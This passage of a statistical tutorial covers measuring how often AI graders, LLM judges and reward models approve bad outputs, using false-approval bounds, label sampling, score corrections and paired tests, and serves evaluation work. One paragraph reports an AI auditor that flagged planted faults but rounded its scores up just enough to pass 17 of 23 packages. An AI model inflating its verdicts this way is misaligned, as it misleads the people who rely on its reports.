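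If a grader approves none of n independent known-bad outputs, its FAR may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the FAR at which a run of n rejections would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − FAR)^n = 0.05, so FAR = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 60 outputs and no approvals, the bound is 4.9%. The number of outputs needed grows quickly as the tolerance shrinks, or if the evaluator wants to allow for an approval or two:

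| Upper bound on FAR | Outputs needed with no approvals | With one approval | With two approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The evaluator should fix the number in advance. Adding outputs until the result looks acceptable makes the bound too optimistic.

Failing to show that a grader is too lenient does not show that it is strict enough. With 60 known-bad outputs and a tolerance of 5%, it takes at least seven approvals to conclude that the FAR is above 5%, because a grader with an FAR of exactly 5% would approve seven or more only 3% of the time. One to six approvals do not establish whether the FAR is above or below 5%.

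Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, found a case of this middle ground among judges that compare two answers. They showed each judge two identical copies of one answer, so any preference was an error. They call such a preference dark current, after the small current that a light sensor produces in the dark. On 102 questions, two judges under two sets of instructions never preferred either copy, which put the upper bound on their error rates at 2.9%. Another judge made no errors on 485 questions, which lowered its bound to 0.6%. But gpt-oss-120b, with one set of instructions, preferred a copy twice in 102 tries. Its error rate was 2%, but the upper bound was 6.0%, just over the study's 5% limit. Usami and colleagues point out that this result fails to certify the judge but doesn't prove that it is defective.

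These figures measure how often a grader prefers one of two identical copies, so they are not false approval rates. The study is useful here mainly because it shows how pooling results can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B correctly declared a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary text, but it stated a preference on all 40 pairs of empty answers and all 40 pairs of blank spaces. Pooling the three groups gives an error rate of 67%, although the rate was 0% for ordinary text and 100% for each of the other two groups. Each group of 40 blank pairs also repeated a single prompt, so it amounts to little more than one observation. Graders do sometimes approve outputs with no content, so such outputs are worth including, but their results belong in a separate row.

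Similar test items cause a milder version of the same problem. In another part of the study, three judges made no errors on 96 pairs of identical programs, which gives an upper bound of 3.1% on the error rate if the pairs are independent. But the pairs came from eight templates. In the worst case, where pairs from the same template always get the same verdict, there are effectively eight observations and the bound rises to 31%.

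### A false approval rate is an average over kinds of error

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four ordinary programs that check mathematical answers against a key. She made some of her known-bad answers by slightly raising or lowering the correct number, so they needed no labeling. One program accepted 16.0% of the answers that were off by one (206 of 1,287; 95% confidence interval 14.1% to 18.1%), and the other three accepted none.

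The 16% is a misleading summary of the program's behavior. The program accepted no off-by-one answers when the correct answer was below 10,000, and all of them from 10,000 up, because its designers had allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. Its FAR for this kind of error might be zero on a test set of primary-school arithmetic and could be 100% on one with large numbers. The confidence interval accounts for chance in which answers were sampled, but not for a different mix of large and small answers.

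AI graders are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold, but their FAR also depends on the mix of errors in the set. Sorting the approvals by type of error, as Xin did by size, would reveal a weakness that can't be seen in the overall rate.

Xin's audit also shows why evaluators should count failures to answer separately. The program that accepted off-by-one answers crashed on or failed to parse about 13% of the correct answers she had rewritten in an equivalent form. If an evaluator counts a crash as a rejection, a grader that crashes on every bad output appears to have a FAR of zero. Xin therefore calculated error rates only from inputs that produced a verdict, and reported separately how many did. The same precaution makes sense for a language-model judge whose reply breaks off or is in the wrong format.

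### Why known-bad outputs need good ones beside them

A grader that rejects everything passes any test made only of bad outputs. Adding ordinary good outputs catches that grader, but another could still pass by relying on a superficial feature that the bad outputs share. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) uses good answers designed to prevent this.

The researchers had judges check whether a technical standard cited in an answer was still in force. For each of 48 standards that had been replaced, they wrote a wrong answer that cited the standard for a date after its replacement and a correct answer that cited it for an earlier date. The two answers differ only in the date, so a judge that objects to every old standard will catch the error but also reject the correct answer. In a pilot, one open model with 32 billion parameters did almost exactly that, and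 it would have looked excellent if tested only on wrong answers. Further controls cited old standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, to test whether a judge objects whenever it sees a newer document on the same subject.

With these controls in place, Shah and colleagues could study a more interesting kind of leniency. They gave the judges an official-looking record of replacements from which they had removed half the entries, so that it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as being in force. From the texts of the standards alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 errors. With the faulty record as well, it caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. (A catch counted only if the judge gave the right reason, but most of the missed answers got no objection at all.)

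When warned that the record was incomplete, the three larger models again caught most of the bad answers they had started to miss, but they also went back to objecting wrongly to standards that had only been updated. A test without good answers would have shown only the improvement.

Known-bad outputs can also guard against leniency when a developer deliberately makes a grader less strict. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated evaluators that flag faulty outputs at MagicSchool, an educational-AI company. Real failures had become so rare that false alarms outnumbered them even at a 1% false-alarm rate. The company adjusted the evaluators to flag less, then used a pool of severe failures that they should always flag to check that they still caught the worst cases. This safeguard is sensible but limited, since a grader can reject every severe failure and still approve many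 ordinary ones.

Finally, the test should count verdicts, not the faults a grader mentions, because a lenient grader can seem strict in its comments. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an AI auditor reviewed packages of research material with planted faults. It flagged one kind of fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but did not lower the corresponding scores as far as its instructions required. In 17 of 23 packages, it also rounded the overall score up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold.

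### Two subsets with different pass rates

Suppose an evaluator has no known-bad outputs but knows the pass rates of two subsets. The identity can be rewritten as p = FAR + J·θ, where J is the acceptance gap. Plotted against θ, this is a straight line with intercept FAR and slope J, so the two subsets provide enough points to find both values.

In an invented example, a grader approves 79% of a subset in which 30% of outputs are good, and 89% of a subset in which 80% are good. The slope of the line is

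J = (0.89 − 0.79) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20

and the line meets the vertical axis, where θ = 0, at

FAR = 0.79 − 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.73

TAR is the sum of the two, 0.93. This grader approves nearly three-quarters of bad outputs.

The method assumes that the grader has the same FAR and TAR in both subsets, which is often false if one subset is harder than the other. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, prove a closely related result for classifiers in general. Two unlabelled sets with different known shares of positives are enough for an unbiased estimate of a classifier's error, provided that the positives have the same distribution in both sets, and so do the negatives. A single unlabelled set is not enough, even if its share of positives is known.

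Political scientists call this method ecological regression, and they have good reason to be wary of it. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, give the example of the 1968 US presidential election. The segregationist George Wallace did best in the North Carolina counties with the most Black residents because white voters supported him more strongly there. The regression slope suggests that Black voters favoured him, but in a survey across the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black voters said they had voted for him.

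An estimate of FAR or TAR below 0 or above 1 shows that something is wrong, though the cause may only be chance. A third subset gives a better check, because its approval rate need not fall on the line through the first two. In the example, a subset with θ = 0.5 should have an approval rate of about 83%. The lower bound on FAR from earlier in this section does not assume equal error rates. For the subset with θ = 0.3 it is (0.79 − 0.30)/0.70, or 70%, so in this case the conclusion that the grader is lenient hardly depends on that assumption.

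The two pass rates also need to be far apart, because dividing by a small difference in θ magnifies the noise in the approval rates. With 500 independent outputs in each subset, the 95% margin of error in the example is about 0.09 for J and 0.06 for FAR. If the pass rates were 0.5 and 0.6, the margin for J would be about 0.45.

### Perturbation tests for reward models

Reward models can also be tested on pairs of responses where one is known to be better. The evaluator changes the wording or format without changing which response is better, then checks whether the model's confidence drops. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a statistical test and applied it to 26 reward models.

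For each pair, the test calculates the model's confidence in the better response, which is the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer it, before and after the change. The drop in confidence is ΔM. Comparing each pair with itself removes the variation caused by some pairs being harder than others. Two summaries follow:

t = mean(ΔM) / ( sd(ΔM)/√N )

effect size = mean(ΔM) / sd(ΔM)

where sd is the standard deviation and N the number of pairs. The value of t shows how clearly the average drop in confidence stands out from chance, and the effect size shows how large it is compared with the variation between pairs.

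The test checks whether t is larger than chance would produce by randomly flipping the signs of the ΔM values many times and recalculating t each time. If the change in wording had no effect, a drop in confidence would be as likely as an equal rise, so the recalculated values are ones that chance alone could produce. If c of B rounds give a t at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). For example, 4 such rounds out of 999 give a p-value of 0.005.

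A reward model fails only if the drop is statistically significant and larger than a margin that the user chooses. Without the margin, a model would fail over even a trivial drop if the set of pairs were large enough. Testing ten kinds of change on each model would also produce some failures by chance, so Zang and colleagues adjust the significance thresholds to limit the expected share of false discoveries.

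In ordinary conversation, 22 of the 26 models showed a significant drop for at least one kind of change. Changes to the responses, especially translating them or replacing words with synonyms, generally caused larger drops than typing errors or stray links in the prompt. Across ten of the reward models, those with larger drops tended to produce worse language models when the training data contained similar changes (a rank correlation of −0.88). But the researchers had picked five models with low risk and five with high risk, which probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be in a typical collection.

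None of this shows whether a reward model is too lenient. The test uses only the difference between two scores, so a change that raises both equally can push a bad response past the pass mark without affecting confidence. Confidence can also drop without changing any approval. If the pass mark is 2 and scores of 4.0 and 0.5 become 3.0 and 1.5, confidence falls from 0.97 to 0.82, but the first response still passes and the second still fails.

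To make the test relevant to leniency, the evaluator could set a pass mark, apply the changes to known-bad responses, and compare approvals rather than confidence. Suppose 12 responses go from rejected to approved and 3 go the other way. If the changes had no effect, a split at least this lopsided towards approval would occur about 2% of the time. The evaluator could conclude that the rewriting makes the grader more lenient, but would still need the FAR to judge whether the grader is too lenient.

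### Are artificial bad outputs a fair test?

Evaluators usually have to create known-bad outputs themselves, either by asking a language model for a wrong answer or by altering a good answer with a fixed rule. The main objection to testing graders this way is that these outputs may not resemble real mistakes, or may not actually be wrong.

Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a case where this went badly. He had language models write a faithful answer and a false one about each of several hundred Turkish texts, then asked three judges to pick the faithful one. One judge, GLM-5.2, was right on 64% of the pairs DeepSeek wrote, compared with 96% on an English benchmark. The gap appeared with 50 pairs and persisted with 500. When Gemini wrote the Turkish pairs instead, GLM scored 100%, which seemed to confirm that it had particular trouble with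 DeepSeek's writing.

DeepSeek's answers were in fact broken, because a limit of five tokens (words or parts of words), meant for the judges' one-letter replies, had also applied when it wrote them. When Ballı finally read the false answers, he found that 81.0% were cut-off openings such as "Of course", 12.2% were identical to the supposedly faithful answer, and the other 6.8% were also useless fragments. After he fixed the limit, GLM's score on DeepSeek's pairs rose to 100%. The larger sample and the controlled comparison had missed the fault because both used the same broken answers.

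Faults like these could distort a measured FAR in either direction. Graders can easily reject a cut-off sentence, which makes them look stricter than they are. Good outputs mislabelled as bad have the opposite effect. If a share m of the "known-bad" outputs is really good, then θ equals m instead of zero, and the approval rate is

p = (1 − m)·FAR + m·TAR

If 12.2% of the outputs labeled bad are actually good, a hypothetical grader that approves 2% of bad outputs and 95% of good ones would approve about 13% of the set. Someone who trusted the labels would take that 13% as the rate at which the grader approves bad outputs, which is more than six times the true rate.

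Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 outputs from each source before calculating anything. The number needed to have a probability C of seeing at least one fault, when a share f of outputs is faulty, is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − f)

To be 99% certain of finding at least one fault, an evaluator has to read 13 outputs if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. The calculation is the same as for known-bad outputs, with faults in place of approvals. Reading 20 outputs is enough to catch a failure as severe as Ballı's, but if all 20 are sound, that shows only that the fault rate is probably below 14%. Testing a FAR of 5% would require reading considerably more.

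Bad outputs made by a fixed rule are easier to check. In a second experiment, Ballı had a program change the first number in each of 50 sentences, but deliberately made it skip 20 of them. Comparing each sentence with its original immediately revealed the 20 unchanged ones. This comparison only shows whether the text changed, though, and whether the new version is wrong depends on the rule.

Planted errors may be unusually easy to spot, even when they are genuine errors. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had a language model plant 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI research papers to test automated reviewers. People checked 50 of the contradictions and found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A grader might notice the poor fit without understanding why the claim is wrong. The automated reviewers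 were also better at finding contradictions close to a paper's main claims than those in minor details, so where the errors are planted affects the measured FAR.

How errors are made can matter as much as where they are placed. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of false citations, GPT-5.1 detected 85% of the fakes made by altering real citations but only 66% of those written by a language model. A test with only altered citations would have shown a miss rate of 15%, less than half the 34% rate for model-written ones. The benchmark also contains 108 real-world entries, but only about 5 to 20 for each type of error, which is too few to show whether the artificial entries are equivalent to them.

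Model-written errors can look natural individually and still be a poor sample of real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of the model-written programs for students' work and rated their mistakes as more plausible than students' real ones. But more than two-thirds of the model's programs had one of two kinds of bug, a wrong condition or a wrong boundary. The students' errors were messier and more varied, and 28% of them fit none of the named categories. A grader that learned to catch the model's bugs could still approve many of the students' errors.

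High approval rates on artificial errors are more informative than low ones. If the errors are genuine, a grader that approves many of them is too lenient and, if anything, will probably do worse on subtler mistakes. A low rate may only mean that the errors were easy to catch, and checking this requires human-labeled real outputs.

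## Measuring false approvals with a small labelled sample

Tests with artificial bad outputs do not show how often a grader approves the mistakes that occur in ordinary use. To measure this, an evaluator can have people label a few hundred real outputs and count how many of the bad ones the grader approved. The evaluator can also use these labels to correct the inflated score that a lenient grader produces.

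### An interval for the false approval rate

The hypothetical grader A approves 85% of a set in which 60% of the outputs are good. Suppose an evaluator draws 200 of these outputs at random, and people judge 80 of them to be bad. If the grader approved 56 of those 80, its estimated FAR is 56/80, or 70%.

The Clopper–Pearson, or exact, interval shows how far off this figure could be by chance. Its lower limit is the FAR at which 56 or more approvals would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the FAR at which 56 or fewer would. Here the limits are 59% and 80%, so the grader is clearly over-lenient if the tolerance is 10%. The calculation assumes 80 independent verdicts, so several answers to one prompt should again count for less. The people labelling the sample should not see the grader's verdicts, which might influence them.

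Random sampling works well here because 40% of the outputs are bad. If only 12% were bad, 200 labels would turn up about 24 bad outputs. If the grader approved 2 of those 24, the interval would run from 1% to 27%, which fits either an excellent grader or a poor one. Most of the labels would go to good outputs, which can't be false approvals. Finding 80 bad outputs would take about 670 labels, or 4,000 if only 2% of the outputs were bad.

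### Sampling by verdict or by true label

The grader's verdicts cost very little, so the evaluator can use them to decide which outputs people should label. Suppose people label one sample of approved outputs and another of rejected ones. Let a be the share of the labelled approvals that are bad, and r the share of the labelled rejections that are bad. Wrongly approved outputs then make up a share p·a of the whole set, and rightly rejected ones a share (1 − p)·r, so

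FAR = p·a / [ p·a + (1 − p)·r ]

For an example, recall the typical judge of code feedback, which approved about 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback when 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Out of 10,000 items, such a judge would approve about 9,440. Labelling 100 approvals and 100 rejections might give these results:

| | Items in the set | Labelled | Found to be bad | Estimated bad items in the set |
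|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 9,440 | 100 | 6 | 566 |
| Rejected | 560 | 100 | 34 | 190 |

The estimated FAR is 566/756, or 75%. Dividing the 6 bad approvals by the 40 bad items found, without weighting, would give 15%, which is far too low because the sample contains more than a sixth of all rejections but only about one in 94 approvals.

The exact interval does not apply to this weighted estimate. An approximate one comes from the log-odds, ln(FAR/(1 − FAR)), whose standard error is

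√[ (1 − a)/(a·m_A) + (1 − r)/(r·m_R) ]

where m_A and m_R are the numbers of labelled approvals and rejections. In the example this gives a 95% interval of 57% to 87%. A plain count from a random sample would need about 400 labels to be as precise, twice as many.

An equal split can be less precise than random sampling. The hypothetical grader B approves only 10% of bad outputs, in a set where 88% of outputs are good. A sample of 100 of its approvals would contain only one or two bad outputs, and the estimate of FAR depends heavily on that count. With 200 labels, the standard error would be about 7.5 percentage points with an equal split and 6 with random sampling. Sampling by verdict helps most when the grader rejects very little and the set contains few bad outputs.

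Sampling by true label means collecting a fixed number of bad outputs and a fixed number of good ones. This is possible when an earlier round of labelling has sorted them. FAR is then a simple proportion again, with an exact interval and no weighting. But the bad outputs must be representative of all the bad outputs in the set. A collection of user complaints, for example, would contain only the mistakes that users noticed. The evaluator also cannot estimate θ from the mix of labels, because they chose that mix.

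### Correcting the grader's score

Once the labels have provided FAR and TAR, the evaluator can solve the identity p = θ·TAR + (1 − θ)·FAR for the true pass rate:

θ = (p − FAR) / (TAR − FAR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. For grader A, with p = 0.85, FAR = 0.70 and TAR = 0.95, the correction gives 0.15/0.25 = 0.60, which is the right answer.

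But the correction is very sensitive to errors in FAR when the acceptance gap J, its denominator, is small. For grader A, using a FAR of 0.75 would give an estimate of 0.50, and using 0.65 would give 0.67. A small error e in FAR moves the estimate by about e·(1 − θ)/J, which is 1.6e for grader A. Grader B has a J of 0.85, so an error of 0.05 in its FAR would move the estimate by less than 0.01. No correction is possible for a rubber stamp, because its J is zero.

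Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the grader's verdicts and the human labels. Leaving aside some small-sample adjustments, it uses the variance

Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·FAR(1 − FAR)/m₀ + θ²·TAR(1 − TAR)/m₁ ] / J²

where n is the number of outputs the grader marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good outputs. The three terms in the brackets come from the uncertainty in p, FAR and TAR. With 1,000 verdicts and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval for grader A is 0.60 ± 0.20. An evaluator who took the verdicts at face value would have reported 0.85 ± 0.02. Unlimited verdicts would only narrow the corrected interval to ± 0.18, since most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

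In Lee and colleagues' simulations of a judge with FAR 0.30 and TAR 0.90, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few values of θ. They also tested the corrected interval on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as labels. The intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were wide, with average lengths of 0.18 to 0.27.

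The evaluator can shorten the interval by choosing how many good and bad outputs to label. Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot, such as ten of each, and then aim for

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1)·√[ FAR/(1 − TAR) ]

They derived this rule for judges with low error rates, which makes it a poor guide for lenient ones. For grader A, it would divide 200 labels into 80 bad outputs and 120 good ones, and the interval would be slightly wider than with an equal split (± 0.186 instead of ± 0.177, with unlimited verdicts). Minimising the variance directly gives a ratio that doesn't assume low error rates:

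m₀/m₁ = (1 − θ)·√[FAR(1 − FAR)] / ( θ·√[TAR(1 − TAR)] )

This allocates 117 labels to bad outputs and 83 to good ones, which reduces the margin slightly, to ± 0.174.

A more serious objection to the correction is that people could simply label 200 random outputs from the test set and report the share that are good. Lee and colleagues show that, with many labels and unlimited verdicts, the corrected estimate is more precise only if

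θ(1 − θ)·J² ≥ (1 − θ)·FAR(1 − FAR) + θ·TAR(1 − TAR)

For grader A, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.113, so using the human labels alone is much better. When a grader's two error rates are equal, J must be at least 0.71 in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are good. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. The labels are still useful for measuring FAR when the grader is too weak for its score to be worth correcting.

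### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), avoids dividing by J. It measures how far the grader's approval rate exceeds the true pass rate on a random labelled sample, and subtracts that excess from the approval rate on the large set:

θ = p − (approval rate in the labelled sample − share of the labelled sample that is good)

We would expect grader A to approve 170 of its 200 labelled outputs, but only 120 are good. The excess is 50 out of 200, or 25 percentage points, so the corrected score is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60.

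PPI++ refines PPI by starting from the estimate based on human labels and adjusting it by a fraction λ of the difference between the grader's approval rates on the large set and on the labelled sample. With λ = 1 it is the same as PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. The best value of λ depends on how informative the grader's verdicts are.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods mathematically. They proved that in large samples PPI always has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. They also proved that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve with the same data. Their formulas give these standard errors for the two hypothetical graders, in percentage points, with 200 random labels and 1,000 further verdicts:

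| Method | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| PPI | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 3.3 | 1.6 |

With Grader A's verdicts, plain PPI does slightly worse than using the labels alone, and PPI++ improves on the labels very little. Using Grader B's verdicts with PPI++ helps about as much as adding 200 labels.

Lee and colleagues point out that PPI goes wrong when the share of good outputs differs between the labelled sample and the large set. The Rogan–Gladen correction can handle this difference, but only if FAR and TAR are the same in both. Suppose grader A is applied to a new set in which only 40% of the outputs are good. It would approve 80% of the set, and PPI would subtract the old excess of 25 points to give 55%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct figure, (0.80 − 0.70)/0.25 = 40%.

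PPI can also hide leniency, because it corrects only the net error. If a grader wrongly approves as many outputs as it wrongly rejects, the correction is zero even when its FAR is high. Evaluators who use PPI for the score should therefore also report FAR.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to keep the error rates in the model without the instability. It estimates θ, FAR and TAR together, but restricts FAR and TAR to 75% credible intervals calculated from the labelled sample. Grader A approved 56 of 80 bad outputs, so its FAR would have to lie between about 64% and 75%. These limits add some bias but reduce the variance. The paper reports a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of the competing methods, and up to about 30% lower when the outputs are first grouped by the judge's confidence. The largest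 gains came mostly with few labels.

Dividing the outputs into groups can also show where a grader is lenient. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as responses of different lengths, then correcting each group and averaging. Each group needs enough bad outputs, so this multiplies the number of labels required.

### Testing whether a model fails too often

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit α. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adapt the limit to the grader's errors. In their terminology a "positive" is a failure, so their true positive rate (TPR) is 1 − FAR and their false positive rate (FPR) is 1 − TAR. A model that fails at exactly the rate α will have its outputs rejected at the rate

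α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α = (1 − TAR) + J·α

If the limit on a model's failure rate is 25%, grader A would reject only 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 11.25% of the outputs of a model right at that limit, so the adjusted limit is 11.25%. Grader A would reject 15% of the outputs of a model that fails 40% of the time. An evaluator who compared this 15% with the original 25% would pass the model, but one who used the adjusted limit would correctly fail it.

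Because FAR and TAR are estimates, the test uses a threshold below α′, by a margin that depends on the number of verdicts and labels. With 10,000 verdicts, 100 labels of each kind and a 5% significance level, a model would pass only if grader A rejected fewer than 7.9% of its outputs. This corresponds to a true failure rate of about 12%, so many models that meet the 25% limit would fail the test. The test therefore remains valid with a lenient grader, but the leniency makes good models hard to certify.

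The 5% error rate is also only approximate, because the paper's theorem allows additional error that shrinks as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for very small samples or rare failures. Their experiments on toxic comments and chatbot safety found that, with a good judge, their test was more likely to pass an acceptable model than a test using human labels alone. Tests based on PPI usually did better still. Feng and colleagues also warn against using the same labels to choose a judge and to estimate its error rates, because the chosen judge's good results may be partly luck.

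### An earlier model of leniency

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, summarised leniency with a simple model. A judge gives the correct verdict with probability P_c. Otherwise it ignores the quality of the answer and says "correct" with probability P₊, which they call its leniency bias. It follows that

TAR = P_c + (1 − P_c)·P₊

FAR = (1 − P_c)·P₊

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives P_c = J, the acceptance gap. Then P₊ = FAR/(1 − J), which is FAR divided by the sum of the two error rates. Fitting the model requires the same labels as estimating FAR and TAR. These labels are used to estimate the share of answers that are correct, the share that are both correct and approved, and the share that are both wrong and rejected.

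Thakur and colleagues fitted the model to judges that used reference answers to mark nine language models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The last two columns below follow from the published P_c and P₊.

| Judge | P_c | P₊ | FAR | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | over 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 96% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 96% |

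Most of the judges had a P₊ well above 0.5, which the paper takes as evidence of leniency. But like Vaugrante and Hagendorff's measure of leniency, P₊ can be high for a judge that rarely approves wrong answers. Llama-3 70B has a higher P₊ than Mistral 7B, yet it approves less than half as many wrong answers.

The published P₊ of 0.19 for JudgeLM-7B looks like a mistake. It would make the judge very strict and imply that it approved about 54% of all answers, but the paper's table of scores shows that it approved about 75%, more than the 70% that people approved.

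These counts also can't test the model, because its two parameters can fit the two error rates of any judge that approves right answers at least as often as wrong ones. Other evidence in the paper suggests that judges don't guess in this way. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 34% of the incomplete ones, so a single probability of saying "correct" describes its mistakes poorly. The model is now mainly of historical interest, since FAR and TAR contain the same information and are easier to interpret.

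### When people could reasonably disagree about the labels

All these methods assume the human label is correct. That was reasonable for the trivia questions, where individual annotators agreed with the majority about 98.5% of the time, but it is less reasonable for qualities such as helpfulness or toxicity, where more than one rating may be defensible.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of asking for a rating. In a forced choice, the rater must pick one option, such as "good enough" or "not good enough". With a response set, the rater marks every option that seems reasonable, and may mark both.

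Making people label every output as either good or bad discards information that affects the measured FAR. Suppose people label 100 outputs as bad, but would have accepted either verdict for 30 of them. A grader approves 7 of the 70 clearly bad outputs and 21 of the 30 doubtful ones. Its FAR is 28% if all 100 count as bad, and 10% if only the clear cases do. If the tolerance is 15%, the grader is over-lenient by the first measure and acceptable by the second. It may simply approve doubtful outputs that people reject when they have to choose. More forced-choice labels would make the 28% more precise, but would not reveal that some of the cases were doubtful.

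The evaluator also cannot work out the doubtful cases from the forced choices. If 60% of raters call an output bad, all of those raters may be sure of it, or only 20% of all raters may be sure while the other 80% would accept either verdict and split evenly. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the underlying opinions can be recovered only when the options cover every case, for example by including a "maybe" that raters must choose whenever both answers are reasonable. Their model treats raters' careless mistakes as a separate source of error.

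The effect can be large enough to change which judge an evaluator selects. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The usual method, which compares judges with forced-choice labels, selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. They argue that the same problem undermines PPI, which relies on a single correct label for each item. The problem also affects the Rogan–Gladen correction, and Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a rule fixed in advance.

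The simplest precaution in a leniency test is to let raters mark outputs as doubtful and to calculate FAR both with and without those outputs. If both figures exceed the tolerance, the grader is too lenient either way. If only one does, the evaluator has to decide whether approving a doubtful output counts as an error.

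## Comparing graders by their approval rates on the same outputs

An evaluator without trusted labels can still find out which of several graders approves most readily, by having them all judge the same outputs. A single grader's approval rate depends on θ, the share of outputs that are good, but θ is the same for every grader that marks the set. For two graders X and Y, subtracting one approval rate from the other gives

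p_X − p_Y = θ·(TAR_X − TAR_Y) + (1 − θ)·(FAR_X − FAR_Y)

If X and Y have the same TAR and the same FAR, the difference between their approval rates is zero for any θ. A gap too large to be chance must therefore come from a difference between the graders, not from the quality of the set.

### McNemar's test

In an invented example, X and Y each judge the same 500 outputs:

| | Y approves | Y rejects |
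|---|---|---|
| X approves | 380 | 55 |
| X rejects | 15 | 50 |

X approves 435 outputs (87%) and Y approves 395 (79%). The 430 outputs on which they agree add equally to both totals, so the whole gap comes from the other 70. If X and Y had the same long-run approval rate, a disputed output would be as likely to have X's approval as Y's. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how far the split is from even:

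(b − c)² / (b + c) = (55 − 15)² / 70 = 22.9

where b and c are the numbers of outputs that only X and only Y approve. Chance alone would push this statistic above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and above 22.9 about twice in a million.

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version of the test to check whether compressing a language model has made it less accurate. This version treats the disputed cases as coin tosses and calculates the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least this lopsided in the suspected direction. For 55 or more out of 70, that probability is less than one in a million. This one-sided version is appropriate only if the evaluator suspected X before seeing the verdicts.

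A common mistake is to compare the two approval rates as if they came from separate sets of outputs. Suppose that, out of 500 outputs, X alone approved 20, Y alone approved 6, and both approved 415. The approval rates would be 87% and 84.2%, and the difference would not be significant in a test for separate sets (p = 0.21). It is significant in McNemar's test, which accounts for the pairing (statistic 7.5, p = 0.006). In a typical case that Kübler and colleagues describe, ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty about 2.2 times too large.

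The result still does not prove that X is too lenient, or even that it has the higher false approval rate (FAR), because X may approve more by recognising good outputs that Y wrongly rejects. People can find out which grader has the higher FAR by labelling only the 70 disputed outputs. Suppose 45 of the 55 that X alone approved are bad, as are 10 of the 15 that Y alone approved. X then has exactly 35 more false approvals than Y, because both graders gave the same verdict on each of the other 430 outputs. McNemar's test on the 55 bad disputed outputs gives a statistic of 35²/55, or 22.3, so X does have the higher FAR. But these labels don't show what either grader's FAR is, since the 380 outputs that both approved could include many bad ones.

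### Several graders, or different outputs

Cochran's Q extends the test to any number of graders. Let k be the number of graders, G_j the number of outputs that grader j approves, Ḡ the average of these totals, and L_i the number of graders that approve output i. Then

Q = k(k − 1)·Σ(G_j − Ḡ)² / Σ L_i(k − L_i)

The numerator grows as the graders' approval totals spread out. An output that all the graders approve, or all reject, adds nothing to the denominator, so again only the disputed outputs affect Q. With two graders, Q equals McNemar's statistic.

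Suppose a third grader, Z, approves 405 of the 500 outputs, and 85 outputs now have a divided verdict. Each of these has either one or two approvals, so it adds 2 to the bottom of the fraction. The totals are 435, 395 and 405, and

Q = 6 × 866.7 / 170 = 30.6

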